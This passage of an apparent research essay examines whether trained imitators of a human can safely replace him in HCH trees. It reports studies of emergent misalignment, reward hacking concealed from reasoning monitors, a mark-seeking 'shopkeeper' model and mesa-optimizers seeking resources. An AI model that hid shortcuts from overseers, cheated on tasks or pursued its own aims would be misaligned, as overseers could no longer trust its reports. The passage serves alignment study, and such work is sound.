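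The misleading version is weaker evidence than it looks, because the transcript still showed that the person had ignored the instruction to answer "J" in earlier choices, so a good predictor had reason to ignore it too. Centaur also did worse on all the spoiled inputs than on the originals, so it was using the instructions to some extent. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score well on human data without reading the question as a person would. A leaf that receives a fragment with the crucial sentence missing might therefore produce a normal-looking answer where Hugh would have asked what the question meant.

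Some differences are in the model's favour. Critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) in *Science* objected that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and responds with superhuman speed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues also found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's. A better memory would probably be welcome in a tree, but it is still a difference from Hugh, and the substitution argument provides no assurance about such differences, even when they look like improvements.

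### Predicting one particular person

Centaur imitates participants in general, but the organisers of a tree need a model of Hugh. Binz and colleagues say they neglected individual differences in their data and hope to add details such as age and personality.

The best-known attempt to model individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and a language model then answered survey questions as each of them, with the transcript in its prompt. The original version of the work became famous for reporting that the model was 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. People contradict some of their earlier answers when asked again, so this does not mean that the model gave 85% of the same answers, as *Identity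 from the Outside* (2026) explains. Models given only facts such as age, sex and race reached about 70% on the same scale.

Park and colleagues have repeated the work with a much newer chat model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report raw agreement on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers, hardly better than the 59.3% it would get by always giving the most common answer. The interview raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

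Even a perfect imitator would not match every answer, because people are inconsistent. If we treat the second survey as a fresh draw from each person's possible answers, a perfect imitator would also score about 79.5%. The model's 6.7-point shortfall then means the total variation distance between person and model averages at least 0.067 per question, whereas the calculations for the 125-leaf tree assumed 0.001. Survey opinions are harder to predict than products of two numbers, but they resemble the judgements Hugh would have to make in a tree, such as whether a risk is worth taking.

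Park and colleagues improved the result further, to 75.2%, by fine-tuning a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and their answers to the same questions. A developer can't do this for a subquestion that nobody has answered. The interviews themselves also contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten.

The simulations did no better at economic games, in which participants divided real money or decided whether to trust someone. Richer information about a person did not reduce the errors, and no prompt-based version did clearly better than predicting the average choice for everybody. The simulated people also acted too much as if they only wanted to maximise their own earnings. What people say about themselves in an interview seems to be of little help to these models in predicting what those people do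 with money.

Human answers to new questions are even harder to reproduce. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test on questions held back from the same questionnaire, the twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on topics such as sharing misinformation and applying for jobs. To score accuracy, they measured the gap between the twin's answer and the person's as a fraction of the scale's range, then subtracted it from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

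| What the answer was based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The language model alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model and over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model itself, and the 500 answers added almost nothing. The correlation of 0.20, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. So a twin of Hugh would answer new questions mostly as the underlying model predicts a person of his type would, and would reflect little of what distinguishes Hugh from similar people.

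The twins were more useful for predicting averages. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which makes it roughly as informative as asking ten people at random. Park and colleagues found that their simulations ranked five experiments well by effect size, although they exaggerated the effects about fivefold. That may be enough for market research, but an HCH tree needs a good answer at each node, and a model that is right about the average person can still be wrong about Hugh every time.

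These results depend on the model and the method. Peng and colleagues tested one way of building twins, and in Park and colleagues' later work with a stronger model, the best simulations agreed with the real person more often than with a generic answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) adds that tests on the twins' existing data can't show whether they could handle really new concepts, and that the classic tasks may have been in the models' training data. All these studies measure common disagreements. The twin studies had a few thousand participants at most, which is too few to detect the rare disastrous answer that matters most for the tree, even if their questions allowed for one.

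### What assistant training changes

Most recursive language-model programs call chat models. Training a model to be an assistant makes its answers less like those of ordinary people, and the differences can matter a great deal when another node acts on the answer.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in some dilemmas, which set self-interest against the common good. In others, which set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did.

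A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. Rewording a dilemma so that "no" meant the opposite action could reverse a model's decision. People did not have this bias. A third study, with 491 people, found the same tendencies in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and colleagues then compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

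In a tree, this would make the answer depend on how the subquestion is phrased. Suppose one subquestion is whether a patient should stop taking a drug, and another is whether the patient should continue. A leaf biased towards "no" could answer "no" to both. A node above that compares the two answers will notice the contradiction, but if only one of the questions is asked, its wording determines the answer and nobody finds out.

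The developers' training produced both the altruism and the bias towards "no". That is a problem even though altruism in a leaf sounds harmless and an organiser might prefer it to whatever Hugh would have done. Assistant training doesn't always make a model less human, however. The Llama that adapted to the slot machines more like a human than Centaur did was a chat model. Developers who want to rely on the substitution argument should probably start from a base model and train it on Hugh's answers, but they would then have to get useful answers from it without the training that normally makes a model useful.

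### Splitting until the pieces are easy

Christiano responds to the worry about unfamiliar questions by arguing that a tree can keep splitting a question until each piece is simple enough for a model to learn reliably. An imitator that can't be trusted with 351 × 5019 may be entirely reliable on 3 × 5019. If the leaves receive only easy questions, it does not matter much that the imitator answers hard ones badly.

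This works well when there is a known procedure for splitting. The program that solved the Towers of Hanoi gave each call one small step in a fixed format, so every question looked much like the last. Christiano's proposal to limit what a node may read helps in the same way, because a developer could train on nearly all the possible inputs if there were few enough of them.

An easy question can still be unfamiliar. The card-sorting test is not difficult for people, yet Centaur did badly on it. Splitting a question may even make it less familiar, because each split removes context and replaces ordinary sentences with fragments and references to other fragments. For example, "Is this drug safe for pregnant women?" is hard, but people have written a great deal about questions like it. Splitting it might produce "Does condition 3 hold for row 12?", which is easy to answer with the right table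 but nearly meaningless without it.

The reply also moves some of the difficulty to nodes higher in the tree. To split a policy question into simple pieces, a node has to understand the whole question, which is not simple. If Hugh does the splitting, the organisers can rely on his judgement, but this takes the human hours already described. If the imitator does it, its splits determine which questions arise, and a small difference from how Hugh would split a question can give lower nodes questions he would never have asked.

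Researchers know this problem from robots and driving programs. Cohen and colleagues review a result by Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that takes T actions in a row. If the imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations that the person gets into, the bound on its total errors is T²ε, because its errors lead it into other situations, where it has had less practice. For 100 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if the errors merely added up. Ross and Bagnell found that a better training method lowers the bound to Tε, at least where the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

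The corresponding method for a tree is to run it with the imitator, collect the subquestions, and have Hugh answer a sample of them. Training on his answers changes how the imitator splits questions, so new subquestions appear and the developers have to repeat the process. After a few rounds, the subquestions may stop changing much. If so, Christiano's reply holds for the questions that usually come up in the tree, but a new type of top-level question or a hostile document can still produce subquestions that no round of training included.

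### Asking Hugh when models of him disagree

A developer could build the imitator to detect when it can't predict Hugh's answer and send him the question, rather than trying to anticipate every strange question. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues does this.

It starts with a list of candidate models of Hugh, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Whenever Hugh answers a question, the weights shift towards the models that predicted his answer well. For each new question, the imitator then does the following:

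1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developer sets α, and a smaller value keeps more models.
2. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives.
3. It gives each answer with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask Hugh.

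Suppose two models remain, and a leaf has to answer whether a 5% rate of side effects is acceptable. One model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the other gives it 10%. The lower probability for each answer is 10%, so the imitator gives each answer 10% of the time and asks Hugh the other 80%. If the question is 3 × 5019, both models might give 15,057 a probability of 98% and 15,075 a probability of 2%. Because the models agree, the imitator never asks Hugh.

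The second step makes the imitator cautious. If the true model of Hugh is among those remaining, the imitator can't give any answer by itself more often than Hugh would. Hugh also answers some questions in person, so the total probability of an answer is at most (1 + q) times the probability that Hugh would give it, where q is the chance of asking him. An ordinary imitator can't guarantee this ratio bound. If q is at most 1% at each of the 125 leaves, a disaster that Hughs would cause once in a billion runs happens at most about 3.5 times in a billion.

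Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true model always stays on the list, and that the imitator asks less and less often. The chance that the true model ever drops off is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person acted throughout stays unlikely with the imitator. Unlike earlier theorems about imitation, theirs allow for a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

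The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Hugh's exact behaviour has to be on the list of candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. The developer has to choose α well below w without knowing w. For the theorem about unlikely events, the world must also respond the same way whether Hugh or the imitator acts. That assumption would be false if an attacker wrote messages to fool the imitator.

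The theorem also allows an enormous number of questions to Hugh in the worst case. Suppose w is one in a thousand, α is one in 100,000 and there are only two possible answers. The theorem then limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities to about 5 × 10¹⁹. Because the sum is finite, questions to Hugh must eventually become rare, but the limit allows far more of them than he could answer in a lifetime. With the same figures, the bound on disasters is uninformative unless Hugh's own chance of disaster has more than a million zeros after the decimal point.

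The imitator may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In a small simulation, Cohen and colleagues' imitator stood in for a travel agent who sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million candidate models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, a client wanted a recommendation about 12,300 times, and the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But this is a much easier case than imitating a person who answers questions about medicine, because the candidate models were simple and included the right one.

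Nobody can write down a full list of candidates with weights for a large neural network. Developers can instead train several imitators and ask Hugh when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this made an imitator more robust. But imitators built from the same base model may share mistakes, and then this method would fail, as voting does. If the imitators all fell back on the same habit for a strange subquestion, they would agree, so developers would not ask Hugh in the cases where asking him would help most.

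Asking Hugh even a small fraction of the questions would take a lot of his time. In cousin_it's tree, asking him at 1% of the billion leaves, at 15 minutes each, would take about 1,250 working years. Asking him also helps only in cases where he would have handled the question well and the imitator would not. If a manipulative argument fools everyone who reads it, Hugh will give the bad answer too.

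### A snapshot of a person

A person can also study an unfamiliar problem for a few weeks and come to understand it better. In a 2025 forum exchange, the researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth disagreed about whether an imitator could copy that process. Wyeth had proposed a safety plan built on imitating people, relying partly on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation probably wouldn't cause human extinction. Byrnes objected that imitation copies what someone can do at a given moment but not their ability to work things out over weeks and months.

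Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose engineers stop it when it reaches the strength of a human grandmaster, then train another network on the whole record of its improvement. Byrnes was sure that this second network couldn't, without further training, continue the improvement to a level far above any human. Wyeth agreed about present methods, but thought a future imitator might do it if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Gwern Branwen, another participant, suggested that a language model could write out board positions with estimates of their value, look a few moves ahead in writing, and train on the improved estimates.

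Byrnes did not object to that way of learning. But he argued that such a system keeps changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for some reason other than matching a person, so the argument that imitation is safe no longer covers it. He imagined a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then continues to train for a high score, it soon stops being kind.

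Wyeth answered that he wanted an agent trained only by imitation, which would learn as it worked because people do. Given a family of learning methods that includes the human one, training could search for the method that behaves most like a particular person. Byrnes asked why anyone with such an agent would need the rest of the plan, since they could run a million fast copies of the person. Wyeth replied that, as with the sped-up Bob, nobody could say what a faithful copy would do after a thousand years of work.

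Byrnes continued the argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). In the comments, he proposed an experiment, which nobody had run: training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. He predicted the model would fail on hard problems that go beyond the book, because he thinks a subject in which each concept depends on several others takes more steps than the fixed number of layers the model runs for each word it writes. In his view, notes would not help, because the model would have to read them from scratch each time, as it does the textbook. One commenter replied that a model could learn to write notes it can absorb quickly, perhaps through reinforcement learning.

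This dispute matters less for HCH than for Wyeth's plan. Each copy of Hugh works for a day at most, so the definition requires little more than a snapshot of him. Anything learned over a longer period has to be passed between copies in writing. For example, a copy that needs the best ideas Hugh could have in 100 days can ask for the best he could have in 99, study the reply, and spend its own day improving it.

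The difficulty also arises within that one day. A day may be too short for a person to learn calculus, as cousin_it argued, but Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights could learn linear algebra from notes at all. Hugh remembers in the afternoon what he understood in the morning. If Byrnes is right, an imitator could match Hugh on short questions and still fall behind him when a node has to master a new idea. That failure would be benign, but the obvious fix is to keep training the model on whatever gets results, which would remove the reason to expect it to answer as Hugh would.

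## Giving the same answers for different reasons

The organisers trusted Hugh because they knew him, especially what he cared about. His recorded answers mostly leave that out. An imitator could match every answer while pursuing a very different aim, and it is not obvious whether that should worry people who only see the answers.

"Aim" has a modest meaning here. A model has an aim if knowing the aim helps to predict its answers in new circumstances.

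### Three models with one training record

Suppose developers train three models on the same 10,000 answers from Hugh, and all three reproduce them equally well.

- The *ally* has come to share Hugh's aims, so it gives whatever answer it expects to help the person who asked.
- The *predictor* aims only to write what Hugh would write.
- The *shopkeeper* has another aim, which Hugh's answers happen to have served so far. Suppose the aim is to get good marks from whoever checks its work. In training, the checker compared each answer with Hugh's, so only Hugh's answer earned a good mark.

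The last name comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant argued that such conduct agrees with duty but has no moral worth. The organisers of a tree have the more practical worry that the shopkeeper may stop being honest if honesty stops being profitable.

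Each model now gets the subquestion "How many of the 210 patients in this trial had liver failure?" The attached table lists three. Hugh would write "three", and so do all the models. The ally writes it because the reader needs the true number, the predictor because Hugh would, and the shopkeeper because the checker has the table too.

The same subquestion then comes up about another trial. The table again lists three cases, but a footnote says that it leaves out four patients who had liver failure after dropping out. Hugh usually misses footnotes like this. A line at the top of the document says that the drug's manufacturer will review the answers.

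| Model | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Seven | The reader needs the full count |
| Predictor | Three | Hugh would miss the footnote |
| Shopkeeper | None | The manufacturer will give this answer the best mark |

Only the predictor satisfies premise 3 of the substitution argument. Its answer is wrong, but the failure is benign, and the all-human tree would share it. The shopkeeper's failure is malign. The ally's answer is correct, but the substitution argument doesn't cover it, so the organisers would need separate evidence of the ally's aims and judgement.

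The ally isn't always the safest of the three, because a model can share Hugh's aims and still have poor judgement. If it misreads a footnote, it may make an error that Hugh would never make.

### A machine with no motives at all

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line.

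Block argued that this machine has no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, as well as on the behaviour itself.

Block's machine would work very well in a tree, though. Saunders described a table containing Hugh's response to every permitted short input, which is a small version of that machine with Hugh as the programmer. The table has no motives, but a leaf that uses it gives Hugh's answer to every question it can receive.

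This supports the first of two positions about motives. If an imitator matches Hugh on every possible question, the exact-case proof shows that its motives make no difference to the tree. The proof would still apply if Hugh himself had helped only for the money, just as the child in Kant's shop gets a fair price whatever the shopkeeper's reasons.

Hugh's motives shaped the table because he wrote every entry, and the machine adds nothing to what he wrote. A trained model, however, has to supply answers that Hugh never wrote. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only one string in 10³⁰ makes sense, that leaves 10⁵⁰ questions, and the training record covers only 10,000 of them.

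### Trusting someone and relying on them

The second position starts from those missing questions. Nobody can check an imitator against Hugh on every possible question, so the organisers need some reason to expect good answers to the questions they haven't checked. With a person, they can use what they know about the motives behind past answers. Someone who knows that Hugh doesn't want patients to come to harm can predict that he won't hide a death, even in a type of report he has never seen.

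The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises her view that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us. If we expect them to do what we want only out of fear, or by accident, we are relying on them without trusting them.

*The Metaphysics of Trust* retells Baier's best-known example, which is also about Kant. The citizens of Königsberg supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but he was not walking for their benefit. According to a popular story, he once stayed home to read a new book by Rousseau. Anyone who relied on his walk to set a clock that day would have had no grounds to complain if the clock was wrong.

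Baier wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later philosophers drop "or at least let down" and treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. A benign failure by Hugh may let the organisers down, but a malign one would betray them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trust involves relying on people both to be competent and to be willing, which is close to Christiano's division between knowledge and motives. It also says that those who monitor and constrain people may rely on them but don't trust them. On this view, a developer who checks every answer from a leaf doesn't need to trust the leaf. Trust matters when a node must act on an answer that nobody has checked, which is most of the time in a large tree.

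The exact-case proof uses the word "trustworthy", but in Baier's terms it shows only that people can rely on the tree of imitators as much as on the tree of Hughs, not that any of the imitators has goodwill. A lack of goodwill would matter to someone who wanted an apology for bad advice, but it wouldn't make the advice worse.

Katherine Hawley argued that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. On her account, trust does not depend on motives, so a customer can trust a shopkeeper who has promised fair prices even if he is honest only for profit. It is unclear whether a language model can make a commitment. If it can, the organisers still have to judge whether the model will keep the commitment when breaking it would serve the model's aim better.

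### Where the two positions disagree

These positions are compatible as stated. The first is about what would follow if the answers matched everywhere, and the second is that nobody can establish that they do. Both sides would reject the shopkeeper because of the answers it will give, but they disagree about what evidence would justify confidence in answers nobody has seen yet.

Someone who holds the first position can say that a motive is just a convenient summary of what a system would do in many situations. We would then learn about the motive by collecting more answers, especially in situations where the shopkeeper would gain by answering differently from Hugh.

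Someone who holds the second view can reply that answers are never our only evidence about a person. When Hugh's friends conclude from a few dozen kind acts that he is kind, they also draw on what they know about people in general, including roughly which other motives are possible and that few people would fake kindness for years. Developers know much less about which motives a neural network might have, or how common each one is.

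Training also makes the match weaker evidence. The developers adjusted the model until it gave Hugh's answers, so they would see a match whichever of the three models they had produced. Likewise, someone who has memorised the answers to an interview will pass whether or not they have the qualities the interviewer is looking for.

Probability theory makes this precise. After seeing the training record D, the odds between the ally and the shopkeeper are

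P(ally | D) / P(shopkeeper | D) = [P(D | ally) / P(D | shopkeeper)] × [P(ally) / P(shopkeeper)].

If both models fit the record equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and 10,000 matching answers do not change the odds. The starting odds depend on which kind of model is more likely to result from training. So the disagreement is partly about whether a model trained on someone's answers also picks up the dispositions behind them, which experiments can investigate.

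### Whether training on answers passes on character

Several researchers at Anthropic think it often does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training a model to give answer y to input x, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character.

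If they are right, training on Hugh's answers should favour a character who would naturally give those answers. An honest, careful person is a simpler explanation of 10,000 honest, careful answers than someone who cares only about marks, so training would be less likely to produce a character like the shopkeeper.

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not mentioning them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

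The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. Marks and colleagues explain this by what the code implies about its writer, who is probably malicious if they secretly plant security holes but probably just helpful if they write them on request for a class. So the same answers taught the model a different character when the questions changed. A record of Hugh's answers used to train an imitator should therefore include enough context to show why a decent person would give them.

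The effect isn't limited to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from three families. The paper adds that an affected model can still refuse directly harmful requests. In a related experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%, although the tasks were artificial and similar in structure.

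Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow training varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict where it would appear. So even if training on Hugh's medical answers passed on his scruples, a leaf might still lack them when answering a question about finance.

These experiments show that a model can learn more from a set of answers than their explicit content. But none of them trained a model to imitate a person, so they don't establish that an imitator would learn that person's motives from the answers.

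### Learning from human characters in stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer, although its humans are fictional. Researchers had a language model write 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the stories, then tested it in ordinary conversations on new topics, 720 for each type of user.

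The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. If this carried over to real people, an imitator could pick up a vindictive streak that appeared in fewer than 2% of Hugh's answers, and a developer who tested it only with polite questions would not discover it.

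A second experiment is more directly about motives. The researchers generated conversations in which an adviser helps with either spreadsheets or emotional support. They then added narration in which the adviser's body language suggests that the adviser likes one kind of task and dislikes the other. The adviser never mentions this preference and gives good help with both. Because the researchers added the narration separately, they could change it without changing the spoken advice.

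After training on these stories, the researchers asked another model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between tasks.

| Adviser in the stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| Likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| No preference | 43% | 36% |
| Dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained neither logic puzzles nor comforting media, so the model had learned a broader preference for analytical work. But the clues came from the narration, and a record of only Hugh's answers has no narration. Developers who want an imitator to learn his motives might do better to also record his working notes and his comments on what worried him.

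The model also learned more from characters who resembled it. In one test, it showed a habit learned from helpful characters in about 50% of conversations and a different habit learned from dismissive ones in about 10%. This suggests a chat model might learn less from Hugh if he is curt, even when his judgement is excellent. Transfer was much weaker when the researchers trained a base model on the stories mixed with ordinary text.

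*Story Imprinting* also complicates Marks and colleagues' account. A story about two people gives no direct evidence about what an AI assistant is like, yet the assistant changed. The researchers suggest that the model applies a pattern to any conversation that the network represents as similar enough, whoever is speaking. In that case, a model could copy parts of Hugh's character without acquiring the whole.

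The model's answers also depend on the text it was trained on before it saw Hugh's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that developers assemble an assistant's character from fragments of many writers, and warns that the assistant's values then come from whatever those fragments contain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, after only 0.22% of the first stage of training, a model's internal activity already had directions corresponding to character traits. The same directions could still steer the model's behaviour after it had become an assistant. On subjects that Hugh's 10,000 answers don't cover, the model's answers may therefore reflect other people's values.

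### Traits with no visible trace in the answers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

This effect involves no imitation of humans, and it probably depends on a similarity between teacher and student that no human has with a model. It largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole network.

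The result gives no reason to expect the imitator to pick up Hugh's kindness from his answers to arithmetic questions. But it suggests that if developers run short of his answers and have a model write more in his style, the imitator might acquire that model's traits, even if Hugh read and approved every answer.

### Whose aims they would be

Even if training passes on Hugh's character, the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. In what they call the operating-system view, the network only runs a simulation, and any aims belong to the simulated character. At the other extreme, the network has alien goals and plays the character for its own purposes. In between, another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet. That actor might stay faithful to the part or use it for other ends, for example by having Hamlet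 argue for higher pay for actors.

On the operating-system view, the predictor and the ally are less different than they seemed. To predict how Hugh would handle an unfamiliar problem, a model has to work out what would serve his aims, so it does much of the reasoning he would do. Although the network only predicts, the Hugh it simulates cares about patients. His concern still affects the answers only through the prediction, so the predictor overlooks the footnote when he would. An unfaithful actor would resemble the shopkeeper.

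One of their experiments counts somewhat against the purest form of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose its task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

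The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be someone else's. If this also happened when a model wrote as Hugh, a preference left over from assistant training could influence what "Hugh" reported. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle which view is right.

### Changing the words without changing the conduct

Developers might hope to identify a model's motives by having it write out its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about this. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally sensitive to the model's written reasoning.

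Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

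*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result in open models. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

Both cases involve training on rewards, not imitation of a person, and neither shows that a model had a secret plan. They show that training can make a model's reasoning look better while its conduct stays the same or gets worse. Imitation could also produce this mismatch. If developers train on Hugh's explanations as well as his answers, all three models will learn to write that they want the patients to be safe. Training on the explanations may help teach a model his motives, but its ability to repeat them afterwards is poor evidence that it has learned those motives.

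## Whether training an imitator produces a hidden optimizer

An imitator that looks up Hugh's answers in a table has no aim, but one that works out which answer will best serve some goal does, and that goal may not be Hugh's. Developers choose how to measure the imitator's error, but not which of these methods it uses. Training finds weights that keep the error low by whatever method works.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

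Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself an optimizer, which they call the base optimizer, because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. If training finds weights that make the network run its own search, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is the mesa-objective.

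Whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer searched for anything. A mesa-optimizer is the whole network running one kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues admit that "optimizer" has no precise general definition, and that a system might have a coherent goal without searching, or search without having a coherent goal.

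The mesa-objective can differ from the objective used in training. In their example, developers train an agent to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and it will score the same in training either way. If it learned to head for red things, it may skilfully find its way to a red chair in a maze where the doors are blue. The shopkeeper, the model that gave Hugh's answers only to get good marks, would be a mesa-optimizer of this kind if it searched for the answers most likely to earn those marks.

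A table of Hugh's answers can never be a mesa-optimizer, because it stores each answer separately. But a trained model has to learn patterns in his answers, and one of those patterns may be a search.

### Why imitating people may lead to a search

Training tends to favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze. Training that favours short descriptions strongly enough might therefore produce the maze-solving program even from a single maze. Hugh's 10,000 answers may likewise be easier to store as the rule "find the answer that most helps the person asking" than one by one.

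Training a model to imitate people might also produce a hidden optimizer because people plan. A model that predicts them has to reason about planning, and it could use the same machinery to plan for itself. Predicting people might even require something like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another".

A toy calculation in the same paper suggests that varied tasks favour a search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the model runs, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then gets

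(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose P is 1,000,000 bits, and building a search worth 20 bits on each task uses 100,000 of them. With 1,000 kinds of task, building the search reduces what each task gets from 1,000 bits to 920. With 10,000 kinds, it raises what each gets from 100 bits to 110, so the search is worth building. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model relies on many questionable assumptions.

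Other features of training make a learned search less likely. Searching takes time when the model runs, so a tight limit on computation favours rules of thumb. Training also changes the model in small steps, and may never reach a search algorithm if a partial one is useless. But a memory for intermediate results makes searching easier, and a leaf that writes out its reasoning before it answers has one.

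The organisers want the model to do some search. Hugh thinks of several ways to answer a question and picks the best, so a model that did nothing similar might be a poor copy of him. The danger is that the model's search has a different objective from Hugh's or lacks his limits.

### Krueger's argument

The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that imitation was especially likely to produce a dangerous search. His argument has three steps:

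1. Developers train a flexible model, with some preference for simplicity, to copy human decisions. It should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which includes planning.
2. The approximation will not be exactly right.
3. The model may therefore plan with different goals or limits from the person's. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, and could be dangerous.

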